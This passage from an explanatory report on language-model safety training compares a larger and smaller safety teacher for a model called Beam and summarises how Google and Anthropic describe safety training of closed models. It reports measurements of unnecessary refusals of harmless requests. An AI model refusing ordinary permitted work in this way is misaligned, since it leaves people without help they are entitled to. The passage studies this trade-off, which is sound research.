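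Beam also provides a rare test of scale above 100 billion parameters. In an early version, the developers increased the safety teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters while keeping the data and method fixed. Unnecessary refusals fell by almost half, but the share of harmful requests handled correctly also fell, by 3.1%. The larger model seems to have been better at recognising harmless requests that sound alarming, though this is a single comparison on a preliminary test.

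### Closed models

Developers of closed models describe their training in broader terms. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 lists both data filtering and reinforcement learning among its safety measures. Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) that it uses the constitution to train its general-access Claude models. The constitution explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. These principles show what the training aims at, but they could be applied through SFT, preference losses or reinforcement learning.
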